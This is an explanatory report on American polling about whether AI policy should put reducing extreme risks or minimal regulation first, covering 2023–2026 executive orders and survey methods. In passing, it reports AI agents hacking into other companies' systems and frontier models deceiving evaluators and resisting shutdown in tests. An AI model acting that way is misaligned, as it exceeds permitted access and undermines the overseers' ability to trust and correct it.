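# What Americans want a US administration to put first in AI policy: reducing extreme risks or keeping regulation minimal

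## The policy choice and how polls measure it

Since 2024, pollsters have asked Americans whether a US administration's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) should prioritize reducing the risk of catastrophe or keeping regulation light so that companies can build quickly. The question mostly concerns a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable systems, known as frontier models. Joe Biden's administration placed some legal duties on these companies in 2023. Donald Trump's administration removed those duties in 2025 and has since relied on voluntary commitments.

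### The two priorities

Extreme AI risks are catastrophic harms, such as AI-aided biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. The worry about weapons and cyberattacks is that people could use a model to gain expertise they would otherwise lack. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, only to a vetted group of defensive partners, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not set, and they cannot stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Those break-ins were far from catastrophic, but they put the subject on the political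 agenda.

The term "extreme risks" leaves out many other worries about AI, such as lost jobs, faked videos, biased decisions and electricity bills near data centers. Answers to a general question about "AI regulation" may reflect any of these, so the most useful questions specify which risks they cover.

Minimal regulation means placing few or no legal duties on AI developers, and deregulation means removing existing duties to get there. Hacking and fraud would remain crimes, but the law would punish the person who misused a model, not its developer. Most polls offer mandatory safety standards as the alternative, which would legally require developers of the most advanced AI to test, secure or limit their models.

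People who favor minimal regulation argue that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and widening access to legal and medical advice, and that premature rules would sacrifice those benefits and help China gain on the US. Supporters of mandatory standards reply that the AI capabilities useful for drug discovery also make biological weapons easier to develop. They add that frontier models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and that failures that are manageable today would be intolerable in systems running critical infrastructure. Much of the disagreement is about whether rules written now would prevent a disaster or merely slow a technology that nobody yet understands well enough to regulate.

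A government can, to some extent, both reduce extreme risks and keep regulation minimal. It can pay for better cyber defenses, prosecute criminals who use AI and test models that companies volunteer, without requiring anything of developers. It can also write rules that exempt most of the industry. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, denied that innovation and safety conflict at all, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

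The two aims conflict when a precaution takes time or money and a company would rather skip it. The policy choice is then whether the law should require the precaution. Polls measure this preference with a forced choice, a question that makes respondents pick one of two or more stated policies. The answer shows which aim a respondent would put first if pressed, though the respondent may still care about the other.

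### What administrations have done since 2023

Most federal AI policy so far has come through executive orders, which are presidential instructions to federal agencies. The next president can cancel them, unlike statutes. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Brookings' *How Harris and Trump differ on tech policy* (2024) explained that the order also called on every federal agency to examine the effects of AI in its own sector. Biden meant the order to maintain American dominance in AI as well as promote safety, according to TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War*.

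Trump campaigned on repealing the order and did so on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. Three days later, he issued a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. He later described Biden's policy as an attempt to "paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

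The AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025. CIO Dive counted more than 90 federal policy actions in it, covering innovation, infrastructure and international security. The plan focused mainly on deregulation. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, says it called for "examining and removing onerous regulations". But the plan also addressed some extreme risks, recommending that the government evaluate frontier models for national-security risks and tighten screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

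With federal duties gone, the fight moved to the states. Preemption means a federal law or order that bars states from making their own AI rules, and its supporters made several attempts:

- Republicans in Congress put a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1.
- On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order could not itself overturn any state law, as the law firm Taft noted in *Executive Order 14365*.
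- On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a House draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about advanced AI.
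- On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and so give way to them, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes.

None of these produced a law. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and it would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November 3 midterms. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been rewriting the bill to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Preemption is therefore hard to assign to either priority, because it amounts to deregulation when paired with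 a weak federal standard, while a federal minimum like the one Trahan is drafting would add to developers' duties.

The administration made its first substantial move on frontier risks on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409. Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and then signed a narrower version, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Under the order's text, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under a separate clause,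 nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The tests do not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

In early August, officials met the leading AI companies at the White House to settle how to handle frontier models. The resulting rules were not public, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. By September, several AI executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, were calling for stronger government oversight. Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’*.

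Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a set of voluntary principles. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an outside auditor is to assess them independently, and a board committee is to oversee the arrangement.

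The accord covers more of the extreme risks than the June order did. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, interpreted it as an effort to avoid new government rules, but noted the signers' concession that it "may make sense to codify" the steps later. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

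In November, Trump expressed both openness to AI rules and opposition to them. He told the CBS program *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails," but added that rules must not leave the United States well behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*. On November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and then stated his opposition to regulation in words that news agencies reported differently. Bloomberg, in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, quoted him as saying that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Agence France-Presse, in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), and the Korean agency Yonhap, in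 Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*, quoted "globalist regulation" instead. Opposition to "robust" regulation would rule out strong domestic safety law, whereas opposition to "globalist" regulation is a complaint about international rules, which Trump had made many times before. In both versions, Trump went on to reject anything that would "stifle" the technology.

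### How to read the polls

Polls on this choice differ first in whom they interview. Some cover all adults, including people who cannot or do not vote. Others cover registered voters or only likely voters, whom each pollster identifies in its own way by asking about past voting and current plans to vote. Likely voters tend to be older than adults in general, and concern about AI rose steeply with age in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey. Accurate polls of likely voters and of all adults can therefore produce different results.

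How pollsters recruit respondents matters at least as much. For a probability sample, they draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for small rewards. Many AI polls use opt-in panels because they are fast and cheap, but some members answer without reading the questions. Pollsters include attention checks to catch them. The Institute bought its June sample from Cint Exchange, a marketplace for such panels, and gave less weight to respondents who failed the checks.

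No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses. Suppose men are 48% of the population but only 40% of the sample. Each man's answers then count 1.2 times (48 divided by 40) and each woman's about 0.87 times (52 divided by 60). Pollsters balance several traits at once; the Institute used gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting corrects only imbalances in traits the pollster measures. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age, education and politics, their views on AI may still differ from the public's after weighting on those traits.

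The margin of error is how far a result is likely to differ from the true figure because of random sampling alone. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin for a simple random sample is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. For 1,007 people and a share of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. The Institute reports 4.2 points for its June survey of 1,007 people. Weighting probably explains most of the gap, because counting some respondents more than others makes the estimates less precise. About 540 equally weighted respondents would give the same 4.2-point margin.

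Because the formula divides by the square root of *n*, a group a quarter the size of the full sample has twice the margin of error. For the roughly 339 Republicans in the June survey, the formula gives a margin of 5.3 points, or about 7 if weighting reduces precision as much within the group as it does overall. The margin for the difference between two parties of that size is larger, about 10 points, so a party gap of five or six points in a single survey of this kind may be due to chance alone.

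Even these figures are optimistic for an opt-in panel. The formula assumes random selection, so pollsters who apply it to volunteers are assuming that weighting makes the volunteers resemble a random sample. The margin of error also doesn't cover the effect of a question's wording.

Pollsters publish their results as toplines and crosstabs. Toplines give the whole sample's answers, normally with the exact text of each question. Crosstabs break those answers down by party, age, gender or other groups. A press release may include neither in full, and a headline figure is hard to judge without the question's wording.

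### Who runs the polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has asked about this choice more directly and more often than most pollsters. It describes its research and polling as independent, but it is an advocacy group that campaigns for caution on AI, including binding federal rules for the most advanced models. Its surveys are useful because they name extreme risks and offer real alternatives, and because it publishes full toplines and crosstabs. But the Institute chooses the alternatives and how to describe them, and its results tend to support the policies it campaigns for.

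Several of the other pollsters have no AI policy to promote. Gallup is a commercial research company that surveys adults through a randomly recruited panel. The AP-NORC Center, run jointly by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, also surveys adults from a randomly recruited panel. Fox News hires a Democratic firm and a Republican firm to poll registered voters together, which is meant to keep the network's politics out of the questions. Quinnipiac University and the Reuters/Ipsos partnership ask about AI among many other national issues.

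A neutral pollster's sponsor may still have a view on AI policy. Gallup has run AI surveys with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technological competition with China. The group has more interest in speed than in caution, so its surveys with Gallup are a helpful check on AIPI's.

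## Polls that offer a direct choice between safety rules and little or no regulation

In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked nearly 1,000 people online what a second Trump administration should do about AI. Robertson (2024) reported the results for Politico in *What voters want on AI from Trump*. The Institute based its questions on positions that Trump and his allies had taken. Trump wanted to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and his running mate, JD Vance, favored open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) as a remedy for political bias.

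One question was whether Trump should prioritize keeping the United States ahead of China on AI or keeping Americans safe from it. Safety led by 15 points. Robertson gives only the margin for the whole sample, but 48% of each candidate's supporters chose safety, so the national split was probably close to 48% to 33%.

Another question asked voters to choose between secure models, which would protect against Chinese competition, and less secure models that might protect free speech. The secure option, which would keep advanced AI from China, led by 43 points. Beating China was the reason to go fast in the earlier question but the reason to lock models down in this one. Someone who mainly feared powerful AI in the wrong hands would have picked safety in the earlier question and security in this one, so both results favor caution. They don't show that voters cared more about China than about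 safety.

The Institute also asked respondents to choose from a range of policies for the new administration. The strictest possible rules drew 29%, and removing all regulations drew 4%. A middle option, removing barriers but adding regulations to ensure that AI is safe, drew 38%. The other 29% were not sure.

Two-thirds of respondents therefore picked an option that included safety rules. But the middle option combined both priorities, so it is unclear which one attracted the people who chose it. Counting them with the deregulators would give 42% for removing something and 29% for the strictest option. The firmest finding from this question is that few people wanted an administration to remove everything.

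### The figures available during the transition

Six weeks before the July poll, the AI Policy Institute presented 1,481 voters with four approaches to governing AI, ranging from pausing the whole technology to letting companies develop it freely. According to the Institute's *New Poll*, 80% preferred mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models, with a government board certifying each new model before release, while 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves and face prosecution if their models were used illegally.

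The Institute wrote that the question forced voters to choose between the four approaches. But respondents cannot each have picked a single favorite, because the figures for just two of the approaches, 80% and 24%, add up to 104%. They may have judged each approach separately, or compared them in pairs that the Institute then combined. Either way, the 80% is not the share of voters who put mandates first out of the four, and it is not directly comparable with the results of later two-way questions.

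In December 2024, after Trump won the election, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (2024) nevertheless cited this figure as evidence that voters overwhelmingly support government guardrails.

The Institute does not appear to have published a question from the transition on whether the new administration should put reducing extreme risks or keeping regulation minimal first. The closest questions, none of which mentions the administration, come from its survey of 1,228 people from January 19 to 21, 2025, which began the day before Trump took office.

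One item in the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* does name limited regulation as a policy. It asked which type of intervention people preferred for keeping a US lead over China:

- Export controls and security requirements, to slow China's progress, drew 45%.
- Subsidies and "limiting regulation", to speed up America's, drew 25%.
- The remaining 30% were not sure.

This is some evidence that Americans don't favor deregulation as a way to compete with China, but each option combines two policies. A respondent with no view on rules for American companies could pick the option with export controls because they would hurt China. Another could reject the alternative because of its subsidies.

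The Institute also asked about a narrower rule, mandatory cybersecurity requirements for AI companies. It told respondents that supporters wanted to protect vital systems from adversaries such as China, while opponents called the requirements burdensome regulation that would deter innovation and limit access to AI. Respondents sided with the supporters by 64% to 15%. But the requirements would serve national security, and people who want to keep AI models from Chinese spies may not want a regulator to decide which models are safe enough to sell.

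That leaves three questions in the same survey, which are the best-known polling on this choice. The Institute repeated them with changes in June 2026.

### Three policies, compared two at a time

The AI news outlet Transformer commissioned the January 2025 survey and reported it in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The Institute described three policies and asked respondents to choose between two of them at a time.

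Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no regulatory requirements. Users would be responsible for any illegal use, and companies that produce the models "would not face additional regulation".

The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than those that already exist. Companies could build them only after further research had proved them safe. Existing models would stay on the market.

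The third policy was mandatory safety standards, which the Institute called "safety mandates" in 2025 and "regulatory guardrails" in 2026. Companies would have to "implement safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models" and account for extreme risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons.

The 2026 figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which covers the survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11.

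| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standards vs. no regulation | 73% to 7% (20% not sure) | 78% to 8% (14% not sure) |
| Temporary ban vs. no regulation | 48% to 18% (34% not sure) | 63% to 17% (19% not sure) |
| Standards vs. temporary ban | 58% to 20% (22% not sure) | 66% to 21% (13% not sure) |

In both surveys, standards were more popular than either a temporary ban or no regulation, and the ban was more popular than no regulation.

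Three pairwise votes don't always produce an overall ranking. Suppose a third of voters rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation third. Another third rank the ban first, no regulation second and standards third. The final third rank no regulation first, standards second and the ban third. Standards would then beat the ban, the ban would beat no regulation, and no regulation would beat standards, each by two to one. The public would have no consistent ranking even though every voter had one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and an option that beats every rival one on one is called a Condorcet winner. Mandatory standards were the Condorcet winner among these three policies in both surveys.

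The order also helps explain the high support for a ban. In June 2026, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over standards. So at least 42% of likely voters (63 minus 21), or two-thirds of the ban's apparent supporters, chose it over no regulation but not over standards. The AI Policy Institute similarly interpreted the 63% more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition.

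When the alternative was a ban, 17% chose no regulation, but only 8% did when the alternative was standards, a milder option. More than half of the people who preferred no regulation to a ban therefore did not prefer it to standards, and some of them had probably chosen it because they objected to the ban.

Journalists can easily overstate these results. Transformer wrote that the public would rather halt AI development entirely than let it go ahead unchecked, but the policy that respondents read was temporary and applied only to systems larger than existing ones. The 48% who chose it in January 2025 were just short of a majority. The outlet also wrote that 73% of Americans "supported" safety mandates with approval by a government board, but these respondents only preferred such mandates to having no rules for developers. Someone who thinks a government board would be clumsy and slow could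 still prefer it to having no rules.

### What changed between January 2025 and June 2026

Between the two surveys, the winning policy's share rose by 5 points for standards against no regulation, 8 for standards against a ban, and 15 for a ban against no regulation. Support for the losing policy barely changed in any pairing. The Institute changed both the questions and the people it asked, so these increases don't establish a trend, though public concern may well have grown as AI agents became more capable.

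- **The certification board.** In 2025, companies could release a model only after a government oversight board had certified that they had accounted for extreme risks. The 2026 version has no board and does not specify who would check compliance.
- **The risks named.** Both versions mention biological weapons. The 2025 version adds cyberattacks, and the 2026 version replaces them with AI "evading human control".
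- **The scope of the ban.** The 2025 ban covered "larger" AI systems. The 2026 ban covers "more powerful" ones, which takes in systems that improve without growing.
- **The duties of users.** In 2025, "all regulation" would fall on users under the no-regulation option. In 2026, "all responsibility for illegal activity" would.
- **The population.** The 2025 toplines describe the sample only as respondents, and Transformer presented them as Americans in general. The 2026 sample consists of likely voters.
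- **The weighting.** The Institute matched the earlier sample to the 2020 presidential result and the later one to the 2024 vote. In 2026 it also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

The missing board matters most for policy. A rule that no company may release an advanced model without government approval is a form of licensing, one of the strictest kinds of regulation proposed for AI. Trump's June 2026 executive order explicitly does not authorize it. The 2026 wording would fit licensing, but it would also fit a law that sets a standard and fines companies that don't meet it. Someone who opposes licensing could comfortably choose the 2026 wording but hesitate over the earlier one. That alone might explain a 5-point rise.

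The 2025 figure is lower but in that sense more striking, because standards led no regulation by 66 points even with a demanding mechanism attached.

Chance also accounts for some of the movement. The reported margins of error are 3.5 points in 2025 and 4.2 in 2026, so the margin for a change between the two surveys is about 5 points. The rise from 73% to 78% is about equal to that margin. The rise from 48% to 63% for the ban is far larger, but the change in the population surveyed may have affected this result the most. Likely voters tend to be older and therefore more worried about AI. They may also be more willing to give an opinion, since far fewer respondents were unsure about this pairing in 2026.

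Two regional polls suggest that support among likely voters was already about this high months earlier. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that they preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 8% in ten toss-up House districts in January 2026, and by 81% to 6% in eight states with competitive Senate races in February. These places do not represent the country, but the results give no sign that support for standards was rising during the first half of 2026. They are also consistent with the idea that part of the difference from January 2025 comes from polling likely voters.

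Question order may also have affected the results, because both questionnaires raised possible dangers before the pairings. If respondents answered in the published order, those in the 2026 survey reached the pairings after 25 other questions. Some of those questions described AI-aided cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear attacks, and one asked whether respondents agreed that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI systems (84% agreed). The pairings then included a policy meant to stop AI from evading human control. The 2025 questionnaire was shorter, with nine questions before the pairings, but several of those also described threats from foreign adversaries.

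Together, the two surveys suggest that the ranking is stable. It was the same with and without a certification board, in a general sample and among likely voters, and under two different lists of risks. The size of each lead is much less certain, and the change over time is even less certain.

### Safety review or AI opportunity

The pairings measure which approach to regulation people prefer in the abstract. That differs slightly from where they think an administration should put its effort, which one item in the June 2026 survey comes close to measuring directly.

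The AI Policy Institute first told respondents that some leaders in the executive branch wanted the government to focus mainly on helping American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors. It added that some officials had more recently become concerned about serious national-security risks from releasing the most advanced models without review. Respondents then chose between two approaches:

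- "Focus more on AI opportunity": the federal government would avoid new review requirements and concentrate on helping companies develop AI quickly.
- "Focus more on AI safety review": the government would "more actively review" advanced models before release, checking for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure.

Safety review won by 69% to 19%, with 12% not sure.

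This item has two advantages over the pairings. It presents both options as matters of emphasis, so a respondent can choose safety review without rejecting innovation, or opportunity without denying the risks. It also gives speed and foreign competition as reasons to hold back on regulation. In the pairing of standards with no regulation, respondents read what standards would prevent but not what a lack of regulation might achieve. The AI Policy Institute says its central questions presented regulation with the counterargument attached, but neither option in that pairing mentions slower innovation, higher costs or competition with China.

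The item also reflected an actual dispute: Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary reviews, only eight days before the survey began.

The wording lists four dangers that a review might catch, but gives no estimate of how often it would catch them or how long a review would take. It does not mention loss of control. It is also unclear whether "more actively review" means that companies would have to submit their models. The opportunity option would avoid new review "requirements", which implies that the alternative includes some, but a respondent could also imagine an expansion of the existing voluntary testing.

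The 50-point lead for safety review is far larger than the 15-point lead that safety had over staying ahead of China in July 2024. Little of that difference can safely be attributed to changing opinion, because the questions differed. The 2024 question named China as the rival, while the 2026 question mentions only unnamed "foreign competitors", and only in its introduction. The 2024 question also asked what Trump in particular should do, so feelings about him may have affected the answers.

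### Milder alternatives to safety rules

The 8% who chose no regulation in June 2026 are a poor measure of how many people lean toward deregulation. Few politicians advocate having no rules for developers. Trump's AI Action Plan recommended that the government evaluate frontier models, and the September 2026 accord commits its signers to outside audits. A voter who likes that approach, in which the government cooperates with developers and imposes few legal duties, might like neither option. If forced to choose, that voter might well pick standards, because no regulation is further from what the administration was doing.

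Four other forced-choice questions in the survey, including the opportunity item, used milder versions of the hands-off position. The table orders them by support for the hands-off option.

| Hands-off option | Share | Safety option | Share | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regulation | 8% | Mandatory standards | 78% | 14% |
| AI opportunity | 19% | AI safety review | 69% | 12% |
| Light-touch oversight | 20% | Formal safety review | 68% | 12% |
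| Voluntary review | 22% | Required review | 65% | 14% |
| Company-led standards | 24% | Government-led standards | 62% | 14% |

Under light-touch oversight, the government would rely mostly on companies to test their own models and "step in mainly after problems occur". The alternative was a formal review of the most advanced models before wide release. The AI Policy Institute introduced this choice with a warning about red tape and slower innovation on one side and a comparison with drug approval on the other. Because drug approval is familiar, the comparison may have made the review seem more ordinary than a new agency with untested methods would. A supporter of light-touch oversight would probably have described it differently, perhaps as letting companies innovate while holding them responsible for actual harm.

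The survey's question about voluntary or required review comes closest to measuring opinion of existing policy. Under the voluntary option, which is broadly how the June order works, companies could choose whether to let the federal government test their most advanced models before release. 22% preferred this option, while 65% wanted companies to be required to submit their models. The Institute did not mention the order or Trump in the question, and many respondents may not have known that the voluntary system was already in place.

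The last choice was about who should set safety standards and judge whether companies meet them. One option left both jobs to the companies, on the grounds that they understand the technology best. The other gave both to the government because the risks could affect the public and national security. Government-led standards won by 38 points, even though this was the hands-off side's best result.

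Support for the hands-off side more than doubles when any of these milder options replaces no regulation, and it triples when the option is company-led standards. The lead for safety rules shrinks from almost ten to one to between two and a half and four to one. Support for the four milder options ranges from 19% to 24%, a small gap for a sample of this size, so it is hard to tell which is most popular. On this evidence, about a fifth to a quarter of likely voters prefer a realistic version of minimal regulation, well above the 8% that AIPI puts at the top of its results.

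Differences between the safety options may explain some of the fall in support for them, from 78% to as low as 62%. The mandatory standards in the first row give the government no stated role beyond imposing them, while all the other options have federal officials reviewing models or setting and enforcing standards. People who distrust the government may like safety rules in general but have doubts about who would run them. Both the safety option and its alternative change from one question to the next, so the figures cannot separate their effects.

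As a partial check, the Institute also asked about individual proposals after giving arguments for and against them. Likely voters backed a bill requiring safety tests before the release of the most powerful systems by 71% to 13%, even after reading that it could slow innovation and give the government too much control over AI development. They supported a formal safety review process by 65% to 19%. Support was lowest, at 59% to 23%, for the government's existing work with companies to test models for national-security risks. It is odd that a cooperative program did worse than a legal requirement. Perhaps the critics' argument was more persuasive there, or perhaps many respondents were reacting to the general idea of government testing without distinguishing closely between stricter and looser versions.

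That last possibility limits the conclusions that any of these choices can support. A respondent who picks required review over voluntary review is choosing between two short descriptions, and most people have never had reason to think about how such a review would work. To show that its panel was sound, the Institute paid the polling company YouGov in 2023 to repeat a set of its questions with identical wording, and it says the results tracked closely. That comparison tests the sample, but it can't show whether the policies were well described, because YouGov used the same descriptions.

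The pairings also offer no compromise. Congress could require companies to publish their safety plans without requiring government approval of any model, or it could make developers liable for catastrophic harm and let them choose their own precautions. Either law would fall between company-led and government-led standards, and the surveys cannot show how many people on each side would accept it. When the Institute offered a compromise in July 2024 that removed some barriers and added safety rules, more people chose it than any other answer.

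## Polls that attach a cost to safety rules

In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, likely voters chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, but they were not asked to give anything up in return. In a trade-off question, respondents can get the rules only by accepting a drawback, such as slower development or a smaller lead over China. This is a harder test because opponents of regulation mainly argue that the drawbacks are too great, not that safety is undesirable, and people who have never thought about the drawbacks can't weigh them.

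Polls that mention a downside of safety rules, such as slower AI development, test support for the rules only if respondents see that downside as a loss, and many don't mind slower development. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. People who expect more harm may see a slowdown as another reason to choose the rules.

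The polls also describe the downsides of safety rules vaguely. None of the pollsters told respondents whether "slower" meant a month or a decade, or what a smaller lead over China would mean for them. Many of the questions also give choosing speed a downside, either weaker rules or more danger. Including both downsides is fair in principle, but a frightening description of one can cancel out the effect of the other.

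*Trump and AI* (2026), a September online survey of 1,007 likely voters, gives a baseline without any stated cost. Asked what they prioritized most when it came to AI, 76% chose safety, 12% chose innovation, and 11% were not sure.

### Slower development

The clearest test of whether Americans would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety rules is Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. The project cares mainly about American competitiveness, so it had little reason to want this result.

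The wording probably raised support for the rules in two ways. It described them as something to "maintain", so choosing speed meant giving up a protection that respondents would assume they had, although Trump had canceled the main federal duties on developers in January 2025. It also combined AI safety with data security, so people who mostly feared leaks of personal information would have chosen the same answer as those who feared biological weapons. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

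Not everyone in the survey who supported rules wanted the federal government to create them. Almost everyone (97%) agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, so most of the 9% who put speed first must have agreed too. But only 54% said the US government should create rules for private AI companies, and 53% said the companies should develop a shared set. Respondents could choose both.

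Gallup does not appear to have repeated the question in 2026. The closest substitute is the Quinnipiac poll published on September 30, the day after Trump and the AI companies signed their voluntary accord. It found that 86% of adults supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Quinnipiac's question measures support for mandatory safety standards more directly than Gallup's because it specifies a requirement on companies.

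However, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal. The question stated no downside to opposing it, but it also offered no rival policy, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding proposal when they see no alternative. The word "independent" may also have raised support. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to. So the 6-point difference between the two polls is weak evidence that opinion shifted after 2025.

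A third poll presented almost the same tradeoff and found a much smaller majority for safety. In September 2025, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned an online survey of 2,000 adults. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 54% thought it more important "to have more government oversight, even if it means slower AI progress", 23% preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. Support for safety was 26 points lower than in the Gallup survey, even though the sponsor wanted strong support for regulation.

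Both polls asked people to accept slower progress, so the difference in results must come from what they offered in return or from who answered. Gallup offered existing safety rules, while Demand Progress offered more government oversight without saying what the government would oversee. Some people who like safety rules will distrust government oversight. Another question to the same Demand Progress respondents provides a rough check. It mentioned neither the government nor any downside, and 76% said that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. That is 22 points more than chose oversight when it meant slower progress. The survey can't separate the effect of slower progress from the effect of the phrase "government oversight", but Gallup's result suggests that the phrase accounts for much of the drop in support.

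Most people also accept delay when companies, rather than the government, would be responsible for it. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll in which 77% said businesses should get AI right even if that slowed progress, and 23% preferred to move fast and risk mistakes. A supporter of minimal regulation could agree with the 77% and still want the law to let companies set the pace.

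### Slower innovation

Slower innovation sounds worse than slower development because "innovation" suggests improvement, while "development" could mean anything AI companies build, including products people dislike. A question that mentions slower innovation should therefore be a somewhat harder test of support for safety rules.

Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May what AI regulation should prioritize. Eighty percent chose "protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" and 19% chose "promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public". Less than half a percent gave no opinion, because interviewers pressed anyone who answered "both" to pick one.

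The sample was good by the standards of AI polling. Fox News drew names at random from a national voter file and reached most respondents by phone, so the bias of opt-in panels is unlikely to explain a majority of this size.

But the question required anyone who chose innovation to accept greater risks to the public, which is how an opponent of deregulation would describe the policy. A supporter would say that existing law already deals with most of the risks, or that new AI tools will reduce others. If Fox had offered "promoting innovation, even if some risks go unaddressed", the 19% would probably have been higher. "Public interests" is also broader than safety, since it could cover jobs, children or electricity bills as well as cyberattacks.

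Not all of the 80% wanted the government to take charge. In the same poll, 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government. The 80% result shows that voters want regulation to put the public ahead of innovation, but it is weaker evidence of how much regulation they want.

### Losing ground to China

Trump and other opponents of strict rules most often argue that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. That argument can persuade only voters who care which country leads, and most voters do.

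RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of US world leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 37% rated it 10. Ratings of their concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical, with 72% at 6 or higher and 38% at 10.

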